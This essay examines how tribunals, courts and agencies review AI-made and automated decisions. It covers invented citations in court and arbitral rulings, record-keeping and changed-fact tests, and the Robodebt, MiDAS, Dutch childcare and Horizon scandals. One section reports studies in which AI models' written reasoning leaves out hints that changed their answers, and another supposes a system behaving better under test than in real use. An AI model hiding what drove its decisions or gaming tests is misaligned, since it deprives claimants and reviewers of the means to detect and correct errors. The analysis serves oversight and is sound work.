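At these rates, fresh review leaves fewer mistakes if more than about 18% of the appealed decisions are wrong. The error rate among appealed decisions can be much higher than the overall error rate, because people are more likely to appeal wrong decisions. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, the AI got 5% of all decisions wrong but 21% of the appealed ones, so fresh review would be slightly better. If the AI's overall error rate fell to 1%, fewer than 5% of the appealed decisions would be wrong, and deference would be much better.

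The argument for deference therefore holds only for some cases. A reviewer could defer to the invented tribunal's AI on routine files but should decide files with conflicting medical evidence afresh, because the AI did badly on those. A reviewer also has no reason to defer on evidence the AI never received, such as Ruth's newer report. Questions of law should always get fresh review, since a system that misreads a rule will misread it in every case where it applies.

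### Invented cases in Georgia and Mississippi

Some mistakes are visible to anyone who checks the text of a decision. Nimat Shahid asked a court in Georgia to reopen her divorce. Her husband had served the divorce papers by publishing a notice, and she argued that he had not tried hard enough to find her after she moved to Texas. The trial court refused, relying on two cases that do not exist. Her husband's lawyer had cited the same two cases earlier and appears to have written the order.

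In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated (cancelled) the trial court's order and told that court to hold a new hearing. It also fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could, for a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were invented or irrelevant.

Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing. Without one, Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the trial judge got the facts right, but the court held that the invented cases overcame that presumption. It did not decide who or what had put them in the order, or whether the husband had searched hard enough. Shahid won a new hearing without proving that anybody used AI or that the result was wrong. If the order had contained equally poor reasoning but cited two real cases, she might well have lost for lack of a transcript.

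A Mississippi case shows how easily this kind of evidence can disappear. In July 2025 a federal judge, Henry Wingate, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and cited statements by four people who do not appear in the case file. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version and refused to put the original back on the public docket. The corrected version still cited a case that does not exist. The appeal judges could read the original only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. In October 2026 they vacated the injunction that had followed and gave the case to another judge, without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

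Wingate (2025) told the federal courts' administrative office in a letter that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity and that an early draft of the order had been filed by mistake. He had removed the order so that nobody would cite it, and the clerk's office was keeping a copy. A second clerk now checks every draft, and staff attach a printout of each cited case. These checks should catch invented cases, but they would not reveal that AI had chosen the result and supported it with real cases.

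Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeal judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. A human judge can't decide a case again as if they had never seen the citations, but staff can rerun an AI-made decision without the faulty material if they kept everything else that went into it.

### Reasons that leave out what mattered

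A decision can also depend on something left out of the stated reasons. In the war-crimes experiment, the defendant's character influenced the judges' decisions, but none of them wrote about it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found a similar omission in AI models. They gave the models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions but gave other reasons for the choice.

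In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reviewer should not assume that a detailed explanation is complete.

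Models have changed since then, so an agency should repeat the test on its own system. It can add an irrelevant note, such as "a colleague thought this claim looked weak", to 200 closed files. If the note turns 30 grants into refusals and the written reasons mention it in nine of them, the reasons omit the cause of the other 21 refusals.

Reviewers can still use an AI system's reasons to find invented cases, wrong dates and contradictions. But good reasons don't prove that the system reached its result because of them. This most weakens review for abuse of discretion, in which the reviewer mainly asks what the adjudicator took into account. If an AI system doesn't excuse Ruth's delay and its reasons list her time in hospital as a factor considered, the reviewer can't tell from that statement whether the hospital stay affected the result. So when an AI system has made a discretionary choice,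 the reviewer should make that choice afresh.

### When a litigant suspects that a judge used AI

T. Matthew Phillips sued a Nevada state judge, alleging that the judge had relied entirely on AI. He argued that a decision without human thought was not a judicial act. In August 2026 a federal court dismissed the lawsuit because judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. The court reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, however the judge produced it. Berman (2026) points out in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI* that no fact in the decision supports the allegation that this judge used AI at all.

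Litigants can still raise the objection in an appeal to a state court or in disciplinary proceedings, according to Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026). This makes appeals more important, because only an appeal can readily change the result. But an appeal court usually receives the judgment, the parties' documents and perhaps a transcript, and these may not mention AI. Wingate gave his account of the Mississippi order only after a US senator wrote to him.

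Courts could require judges to keep a private log of any AI they used for more than spelling or formatting. Judges may object that their deliberations are confidential, and that every losing party would ask to see the log. An appeal court could read the log privately, and only after a litigant identified a specific warning sign, such as an invented case. This would protect judges from speculative requests, but it would not detect a judge who relied on AI and checked the citations. Fresh review offers some protection in such cases, because the reviewer decides the whole question again and does not need to know whether AI wrote the first answer.

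### Setting aside an arbitrator's award

People who agree to arbitration usually give up that protection. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, American courts can set aside an award if there was corruption, evident bias or serious procedural misconduct, or if the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties gave. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is not enough.

James LaPaglia tried to use the last two grounds after losing an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the Steam gaming platform. He alleged in his petition that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. Reynolds reports in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* that LaPaglia cited factual claims that appeared nowhere in the evidence, and the fact that the award was issued over the holidays, 15 days after the final briefs. He also cited ChatGPT's assessment that one paragraph looked AI-generated,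 which is weak evidence because people can also write awkward or repetitive prose. Valve replied that LaPaglia's own petition attributed a quotation to a case that did not contain it.

The court dismissed LaPaglia's petition in December 2025 without considering whether the arbitrator had used AI. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts power to hear such a challenge. LaPaglia needed another basis for jurisdiction, and his dispute did not involve the $75,000 required for the one he relied on, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025). The case left open whether reliance on AI is a ground for setting aside an award.

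In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitral award because the arbitrator had probably delegated the decision to AI, which breached the procedure. The arbitrator had dismissed a claim for about C$1.2 million because it missed a 90-day deadline, and every legal authority in the award was invented. The court inferred the delegation from the invented authorities, without expert evidence. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) explains that the court rejected the argument that the award contravened public policy, because a legal error is not a ground for annulment under Quebec law. The court told the parties to appoint a new arbitrator.

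The arbitrator later told a trade publication that he had written the award himself and then asked an AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, the invented cases did not influence his decision, and the court drew the wrong conclusion about who made it. A dated copy of his draft could have supported his account.

Other countries would treat such an award differently. In England the challenger must show that the irregularity caused substantial injustice, so a challenge could fail if the result would have been the same without the invented cases. In France only a natural person may act as an arbitrator, and a court could annul an award that AI had actually decided. Parties who want someone to check whether the arbitrator was right should agree, before the case starts, on an appeal to a second arbitrator and on what records the first must keep.

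### What the record should contain

An agency can keep a more useful record of an AI-made decision than any court can keep of a judge's thinking.

| What to keep | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The model, its exact version and its settings | Run the case again on the same system, and find out whether an update changed the result |
| The instructions, including any hidden from the claimant | Check whether the agency described the rule correctly |
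| Everything the system received, including summaries and search results | Find missing pages, and evidence that a summary left out |
| The complete output, including any score or draft | Compare the first answer with the letter the claimant received |
| Results from repeated runs of the unchanged file | Tell a stable answer from one that depended on luck |
| Every human edit, who made it and how long they had the file open | Judge whether a person decided the case or only signed it |
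| Results with one fact changed | Find out which facts the outcome depended on |

When the agency makes a decision, it should automatically save everything except the repeated runs and changed-fact tests. It can do these tests if somebody appeals, but only while it can still use the version of the system that made the decision. The contract with the vendor should therefore guarantee access to that version until the appeal deadline has passed and any appeals are over. If the vendor can't promise this, the agency should run the tests on every refusal before it loses access.

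In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes letting claimants change the facts in their own files and see whether the result changes. They would have 30 days to ask for access and could run up to 50 tests on the version of the model that made the decision. The organisation would keep its logs for three years, and missing evidence would count against it. Claimants would not see the model's inner workings, so the vendor could not easily refuse on grounds of secrecy.

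A company could cheat by making its system behave better during tests than in real decisions. Stewart suggests unannounced audits and penalties to deter this. More simply, the reviewer can run the unchanged file first. If the test system usually grants a claim that the real one refused, either the two systems differ or the original refusal was a fluke, and both are reasons to look more closely.

### Daniel's appeal

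Daniel appeals against his refusal, and the tribunal asks for the record. The system's instructions were to refuse anyone whom the medical evidence showed to be fit for work. Its input was complete, including his employer's letter and his doctor's report, which mentioned good days. Its output was the conclusion that "the medical evidence as a whole" showed he could work. An official had the file open for 40 seconds and changed nothing, so the decision was AI-made despite the official's signature.

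Staff then run the file ten times unchanged and ten times with each of three changes.

| Change to the file | Refusals in ten runs |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A woman's name instead of Daniel's | 10 |
| The remark about good days deleted | 0 |
| The remark reworded as "his symptoms vary from day to day" | 1 |

Ten refusals out of ten make it likely that the system would refuse him at least three quarters of the time, though they don't prove that it always would. The refusal therefore depended on the remark about good days rather than on bad luck, and the written reasons never mentioned that remark. A sentence with much the same meaning nearly always led to a grant, so the system also reacted more to the doctor's wording than to its meaning.

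In such a test, the result should change when staff delete a fact that matters, so a change does not by itself prove a mistake. If the file had contained a second remark that the system treated as proof of fitness, the result would have changed only if staff had deleted both.

The tribunal must still decide whether good days make a person fit for work. The tests show that the refusal depended on a mistaken reading of the rule, although it looked like a finding of fact. A reviewer looking for clear error might have left it in place, because it cited a real medical report and reached a plausible conclusion. The tribunal reviews the question of law afresh. Someone who can work only on good days can't keep a job, so Daniel is unable to work within the meaning of the scheme. The tribunal reverses the refusal and awards the benefit from the date of his application.

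### Checking an appeal system for five kinds of failure

Stewart also sorts the obstacles to challenging an algorithm's decision into five types, which make a useful checklist for an agency. The last two columns show how they apply to Daniel.

| Failure | How it could have stopped Daniel | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | His letter gives no reason | A notice that names the evidence behind the refusal |
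| Explanation without evidence | The letter blames his medical evidence, but he can't check how the system used it | Access to the record and to changed-fact tests |
| Evidence without a forum | He can prove the mistake but has nowhere to take it | A tribunal that he can afford to use |
| A forum without standards | Reviewers reverse or uphold as they like | Published standards of review |
| Standards without remedies | The tribunal agrees with him but returns the case to the same system, which refuses him again | Power to make the award itself |

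Stewart thinks most laws on automated decisions address only opacity. A right to an explanation would not have been enough for Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced with the help of a risk score. He could not check how the tool had weighed the information about him, and the state's supreme court upheld the tool's use in 2016.

Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithms from 19 countries. Among the cases that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they obtained none. They lost all four cases in which they received a detailed explanation but no evidence. Six of the eight cases lost despite evidence were against online platforms, which a US immunity law protected regardless of what the plaintiffs had learned about the algorithms. These figures do not prove that access to evidence wins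 cases, because lawyers probably drop weak claims before trial and strong claims are more likely to win access. Stewart also classified all the cases alone and counted settlements of at least $50,000 as successes.

Changed-fact tests also help only if somebody thinks of the right fact to change. Stewart would provide a standard set of 10 to 15 tests covering characteristics such as age and sex, which would have found nothing wrong in Daniel's file, and Daniel had no reason to suspect two words in his doctor's report. Rather than leaving the testing to claimants, agency staff should delete or reword each important statement in the medical evidence in turn whenever somebody appeals, and give the claimant the results before the hearing.

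## Correcting every case affected by the same fault

The tribunal's ruling gives Daniel his benefit but does nothing for the other 4,999 people the same system wrongly refused that year. A tribunal usually decides only the case in front of it, so an agency can comply with the ruling by paying the winner and changing nothing else.

Public bodies in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom each repeated a fault for years, even though people could appeal. None of them used modern AI. The Australian and Michigan systems mostly compared income records, and the British one was accounting software. The Dutch authority applied a harsh legal rule to families whom officials and a risk model had selected. People made many of the decisive choices, including carrying on after the first warnings. The four cases are still useful for judging AI-made decisions, because they show how long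 the same error can continue across many cases even when some people appeal successfully.

### Robodebt and 431 unpublished rulings

Some Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 the government took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the earnings they had reported. A student might have earned $13,000 in half a year of work and claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. Averaging assigned her an income of $500 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden income the whole time she was on benefits. If she could not disprove this, the system issued her a debt.

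*Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports that in-house lawyers advised in December 2014, before Robodebt began, that income averaging was inconsistent with the law. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal that first heard Robodebt appeals questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. The tribunal sat in private and did not publish its decisions.

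In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, asked the department to answer specific legal questions. The department sent written submissions that did not address two of them, and it did not attend the hearing. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against this or any other unfavourable ruling at that level, and did not mention Carney's ruling to the tribunal in later cases. An appeal would have gone to a second tier, which usually publishes its decisions. A recommendation in May 2018 included a warning that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department kept averaging everyone else's income after individual appellants won.

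The manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key ruling. She told the later Royal Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year (The New Daily, 2023). That is about 33 decisions per person. One person searching all the decisions for the word "averaging" would have found the pattern.

Other checks failed too. The department paused the system in January 2017 after public criticism, then restarted it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another misled colleagues preparing the original proposal for ministers. The scheme stopped only after the government's chief legal adviser concluded in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke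 the law. By then the government had wrongly claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS in 2013, after a deep recession. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). MiDAS looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported, and sent claimants a questionnaire. Many never saw it because it went to an online account they no longer used, and the system could treat a missing reply as fraud. In a mistake much like Robodebt's, the agency had also averaged quarterly wages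 in 72% of one group of cases that the state later reversed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017).

Few of the accused appealed. Michigan Public (2017) reported that appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases and that 62,784 cases had gone unappealed, which puts the appeal rate at about 7%. The backlog of all appeals against the agency passed 26,000 in April 2015, and judges sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that did not involve fraud, according to an audit that FOX 17 (2016) described.

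Winning a case did not always end the accusations. InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency* reports that one claimant, Daniel Di Gregorio, kept receiving fraud letters after a judge had ruled on his case. When Grant Bauserman sued on behalf of everyone affected, the agency replied that the system had worked because he had appealed and received a refund. By that reasoning, one refund would show that the system worked no matter how many times the agency had made the same mistake.

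The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and a federal court settlement made the change binding in 2017, but the old findings stood until the state re-examined them. The state reviewed all 62,784 unappealed cases without waiting for anyone to apply. It reversed about 44,000 of them and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone. The totals imply that it also reversed about 44% of the findings in which staff took some part, so human involvement was not much of a safeguard. An often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

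Bauserman's lawsuit took almost nine years and reached far fewer people. The state argued that the plaintiffs had missed a six-month deadline for suing it. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2019, but its ruling also reduced how many people could claim, according to the State of Michigan (2022). Just over 3,000 people eventually shared $20 million, Bridge Michigan reported. The agency had first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

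### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In Australia and Michigan, many reviewers recognised the mistake when they saw it. In the Netherlands, the highest court for benefit cases upheld it.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked their costs later. Parents had to show they had paid the full cost, including their own contribution. If a family owed its childcare provider €10,000 and could prove payment of only €9,500, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros over a missing form or a small shortfall. From 2013, officials used a risk model to help choose which applications to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials also treated all customers of some childcare agencies as suspected fraudsters.

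When parents appealed, some lower courts looked for a way to reduce the repayments. But the Council of State, the court of last resort for these cases, held that the law required parents to repay either everything or nothing, and lower courts followed it. Appeals therefore led courts to apply the harsh interpretation more uniformly instead of correcting it. The Council of State changed course in October 2019 and accepted that the authority could ask for a proportionate amount.

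A parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. It blamed ministers, the tax authority, Parliament itself and the courts, and the government resigned a month later. The Council of State acknowledged in a 2021 review of its own rulings that it had kept to its strict approach for too long. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, but parents had to come forward, and tens of thousands did.

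The problem here was in the published rulings themselves, so publishing rulings would not have helped. An auditor could have counted the families who had lost an entire benefit over a small shortfall and warned about the problem without first deciding whether the court had read the law correctly.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999 the British Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by the company that became Fujitsu Services. Faults in the software sometimes made it look as if money was missing from a branch. The Post Office required subpostmasters, who ran the branches, to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Over about 15 years, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, mostly in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself.

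English law made it hard for defendants to challenge Horizon's records. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of Horizon's faults, and defendants seldom knew enough to ask for it. The Post Office told some of them that nobody else was having trouble. Many defendants pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to avoid prison, which left them few grounds for appeal.

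The fault came to light when 555 subpostmasters sued together. In December 2019 the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but three years later the courts had cleared only about 100 people. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without anyone having to apply. The Act excluded people whose appeals the Court of Appeal had already rejected, so some people who had appealed were worse off than those who never had.

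The presumption was still the law after the scandal, in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. The consultation closed that April and did not itself change the law. A tribunal that reviews AI-made decisions should not adopt a similar presumption. The agency should have to produce test results for the version of the AI system it used before the tribunal treats the system's output as evidence.

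### From one ruling to every affected case

Publishing rulings is the easiest remedy for what went wrong in Australia. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level rulings that involve significant conclusions of law, and the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must now publish them. Kyrou explains that the new tribunal's president must also report recurring problems to ministers, and can send an important case to a senior panel whose ruling other members have to consider. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend, which Carney could not do. Kyrou concedes that the department could still have avoided a ruling by the panel by offering to settle. Agencies should therefore have to report how many cases they settle and on what point, because otherwise they could keep avoiding a ruling by settling with everyone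 who finds the fault.

The agency must also act on what the tribunal publishes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four Australian agencies and found that most had no agency-wide way of using tribunal results to improve their decisions. It recommended quarterly reports to senior managers on trends in rulings and settlements.

An agency may honestly believe that a ruling is wrong. In October 2024 Australia's social services department announced that it would recalculate some other old debts using its own reading of the law, although a tribunal ruling two months earlier had cast doubt on that reading. The High Court unanimously accepted the department's reading in June 2026, according to Lye, the department's secretary. An agency is entitled to resist a ruling, but it should take a test case to a higher court, where a loss would publicly bind it.

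Once a ruling identifies a fault, the agency has to find everyone else the fault affected. If Daniel's agency can't search its records by diagnosis, it can correct the software and run all 40,000 refusals through it again. Suppose the result changes in 5,400 of them. People could re-decide those in 2,700 hours, at half an hour each. Staff should then check a random 3,000 of the 34,600 refusals that did not change. If they find no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that it has missed no more than about 35 people.

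The agency should reopen these cases itself, because people who did not appeal the first time will often not apply the second time either. Australia returned the money it had collected through Robodebt without making people sue, but it paid later compensation only to those who registered. The new $475 million settlement, approved in June 2026, closed to late registrations on 15 May, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered (The New Daily, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, 2026), well under half of the 433,000 whom the government had wrongly pursued, although the two groups may not match exactly.

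The agency should repay the original sum with interest, because someone who went without $10,000 for three years may have borrowed to pay the rent. It should refund any penalties and collection costs. It must also correct what it told others. Stewart gives the example of a bureau that admits an error but never updates the record. An agency that reported somebody to a debt collector or the police must withdraw the report and then check that its own software has stopped sending letters.

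### Audits and a threshold for stopping the system

All of this depends on somebody winning an appeal on the right point. An audit needs no such win, and it works even if every court makes the same mistake, provided the auditors look at outcomes. The agency still needs appeals to learn facts missing from the file, like those Ruth supplied.

The number of cases to audit depends on what the agency wants to know. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, it needs about

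n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

random cases. If the error rate is about 5% and the margin is one percentage point, n is 1,825. The number is almost the same whether the agency decides 100,000 cases a year or ten million.

Finding a rare fault by random sampling takes a large sample. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains no affected cases is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3,000.

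| What the agency wants | Random cases needed |
|---|---|
| A 5% error rate measured to within two points | About 460 |
| A 5% error rate measured to within one point | About 1,825 |
| A 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 case in 100 | About 300 |
| A 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 case in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| A 95% chance of seeing that rarer fault three times | About 6,300 |

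Reviewers may not recognise a rare fault if they see it only once. If 5% of all decisions are wrong, a sample of 3,000 contains about 150 mistakes, and the one caused by the rare fault may look like any other.

A small sample is enough to detect the worst faults. In MiDAS's first month, one official could have re-decided 20 of the fraud findings it made on its own, and about 17 would probably have been wrong. With a true error rate of 85%, the chance of finding ten or fewer wrong is about 1 in 4,000.

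An audit is of little use if managers can argue about each result, so the agency should decide in advance which results will suspend automatic refusals. Suppose it audits 200 random refusals a month and expects 5% of them, or ten, to be wrong. It could suspend automatic refusals whenever 18 or more are wrong. If the error rate is still 5%, this will happen by chance in about 1.2% of months, or once in seven years. If the rate has doubled to 10%, there is about a 70% chance of a suspension in the first month and more than a 90% chance within two. Some events, such as a court ruling that the system misapplies the law, should also trigger a suspension at once. During a suspension, the AI can go on granting clear claims while people decide the rest.

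An agency should prove that the fault is gone before it restarts a system. Robodebt restarted in 2017 after changes that improved people's experience of it, but it still averaged their income. Daniel's agency should add 100 files that mention good days to its fixed set of test cases, and run the set through every later version before installing it, which software engineers call a regression test. The set should also include claimants who are fit for work, because otherwise a version that granted every claim would pass.

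The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider giving an independent body the power to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all the commission's recommendations at least in principle, but in March 2026 Kate Chaney (2026), a member of Parliament, was still calling for a law on how the public service uses automated decisions.

### Why quality review failed at the veterans' board

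Agencies with human adjudicators have run audits for decades, and some of those audits achieved very little. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), David Ames, Cassandra Handan-Nader, Daniel Ho and David Marcus studied a programme at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. A computer picked about one in 20 draft decisions at random, and lawyers checked them before the board sent them out. Because the choice was random, the researchers could compare checked decisions with unchecked ones. The checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court above the board found fault.

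The programme's purpose explains much of this. The board used the checks to produce an accuracy score for its managers and for Congress, and flagging more mistakes lowered the score. Reviewers flagged only clear errors. The board reported that more than 90% of its decisions were accurate, while the court above it sent back most of the decisions that veterans appealed. Both figures could be true, because appealed decisions are worse than average, but the gap should have prompted somebody to check the reviewers.

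*Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), by the same four researchers, compares the board with the agencies that decide disability and immigration cases. The Social Security Administration did better when it recorded why each decision was wrong and looked for patterns. A vendor or agency with an AI system to defend will be tempted to copy the veterans' board. The system's auditors should therefore work for somebody else, re-decide each case without deference to the original decision, and publish the instructions they follow. Another team should check some of the decisions they passed.

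### Cost, finality and people who won by mistake

Reopening every case can cost more than the mistake did. For decades Australia also used a method called income apportionment. Unlike Robodebt, it used people's real payslips, but when a payslip covered different dates from a benefit fortnight, officials spread the pay evenly over the days it covered. The law generally did not allow this. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that the method may have affected 5.5 million debts, held by about three million people.

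The department checked a sample of 970 debts. The method had affected 63% of them, and the typical correction was under $100. Recalculating one debt takes 7.5 to 30 hours, partly because staff may have to ask former employers for old records. Even at 7.5 hours each, correcting 63% of all the debts would take about 26 million hours, or a year's work for about 16,000 staff who would otherwise be processing claims from people who need money now.

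The government chose a rougher remedy, a single payment of up to $600 for each affected debt. This is a sensible way to deal with small sums. But people have to apply, and the main deadline is 29 January 2027, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*. About half the debts belong to people who no longer receive benefits, and most of those affected probably don't know it. The government could have automatically paid those whose bank details it already had.

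The average affected debt is 19 years old, and most of the difficulty in correcting these debts comes from their age. Daniel's agency can correct a year of mistakes in 2,700 hours because it has the files and knows where the claimants live. The cost of correction is therefore mainly a reason to audit early.

Finality is a stronger objection to reopening cases when somebody else has relied on the result. If an AI system wrongly decided 1,000 disputes between landlords and tenants, reopening them could force people out of homes they had moved into in good faith. The body that ran the system should let those decisions stand and compensate the people who wrongly lost. But in a benefit case, the other side is the agency that made the mistake, so it has little claim to finality. It can also spare claimants worry by re-deciding their cases and writing only to those who gain. The Royal Commission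 wanted finality to protect claimants as well, and recommended restoring a six-year limit on the government's power to sue over old debts.

A fault can also have helped some people. When the department recalculated 409 of the sampled debts, 66% went down, but 31% went up. Correcting all of them would mean demanding more money in almost a third of cases. People would then receive unexpected debts for mistakes they didn't make, which is what made Robodebt and the Dutch scandal so harmful. It would also discourage claimants from reporting a fault, since they might end up owing money.

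The agency should therefore correct past decisions only in the claimant's favour. If someone is still receiving a benefit by mistake, the agency can decide the claim again, give reasonable notice and stop future payments, without asking for the earlier payments back. The exception is a claimant who lied to get the benefit. A person should hear from the claimant before deciding whether they lied, so that the agency does not repeat MiDAS's automatic accusations.
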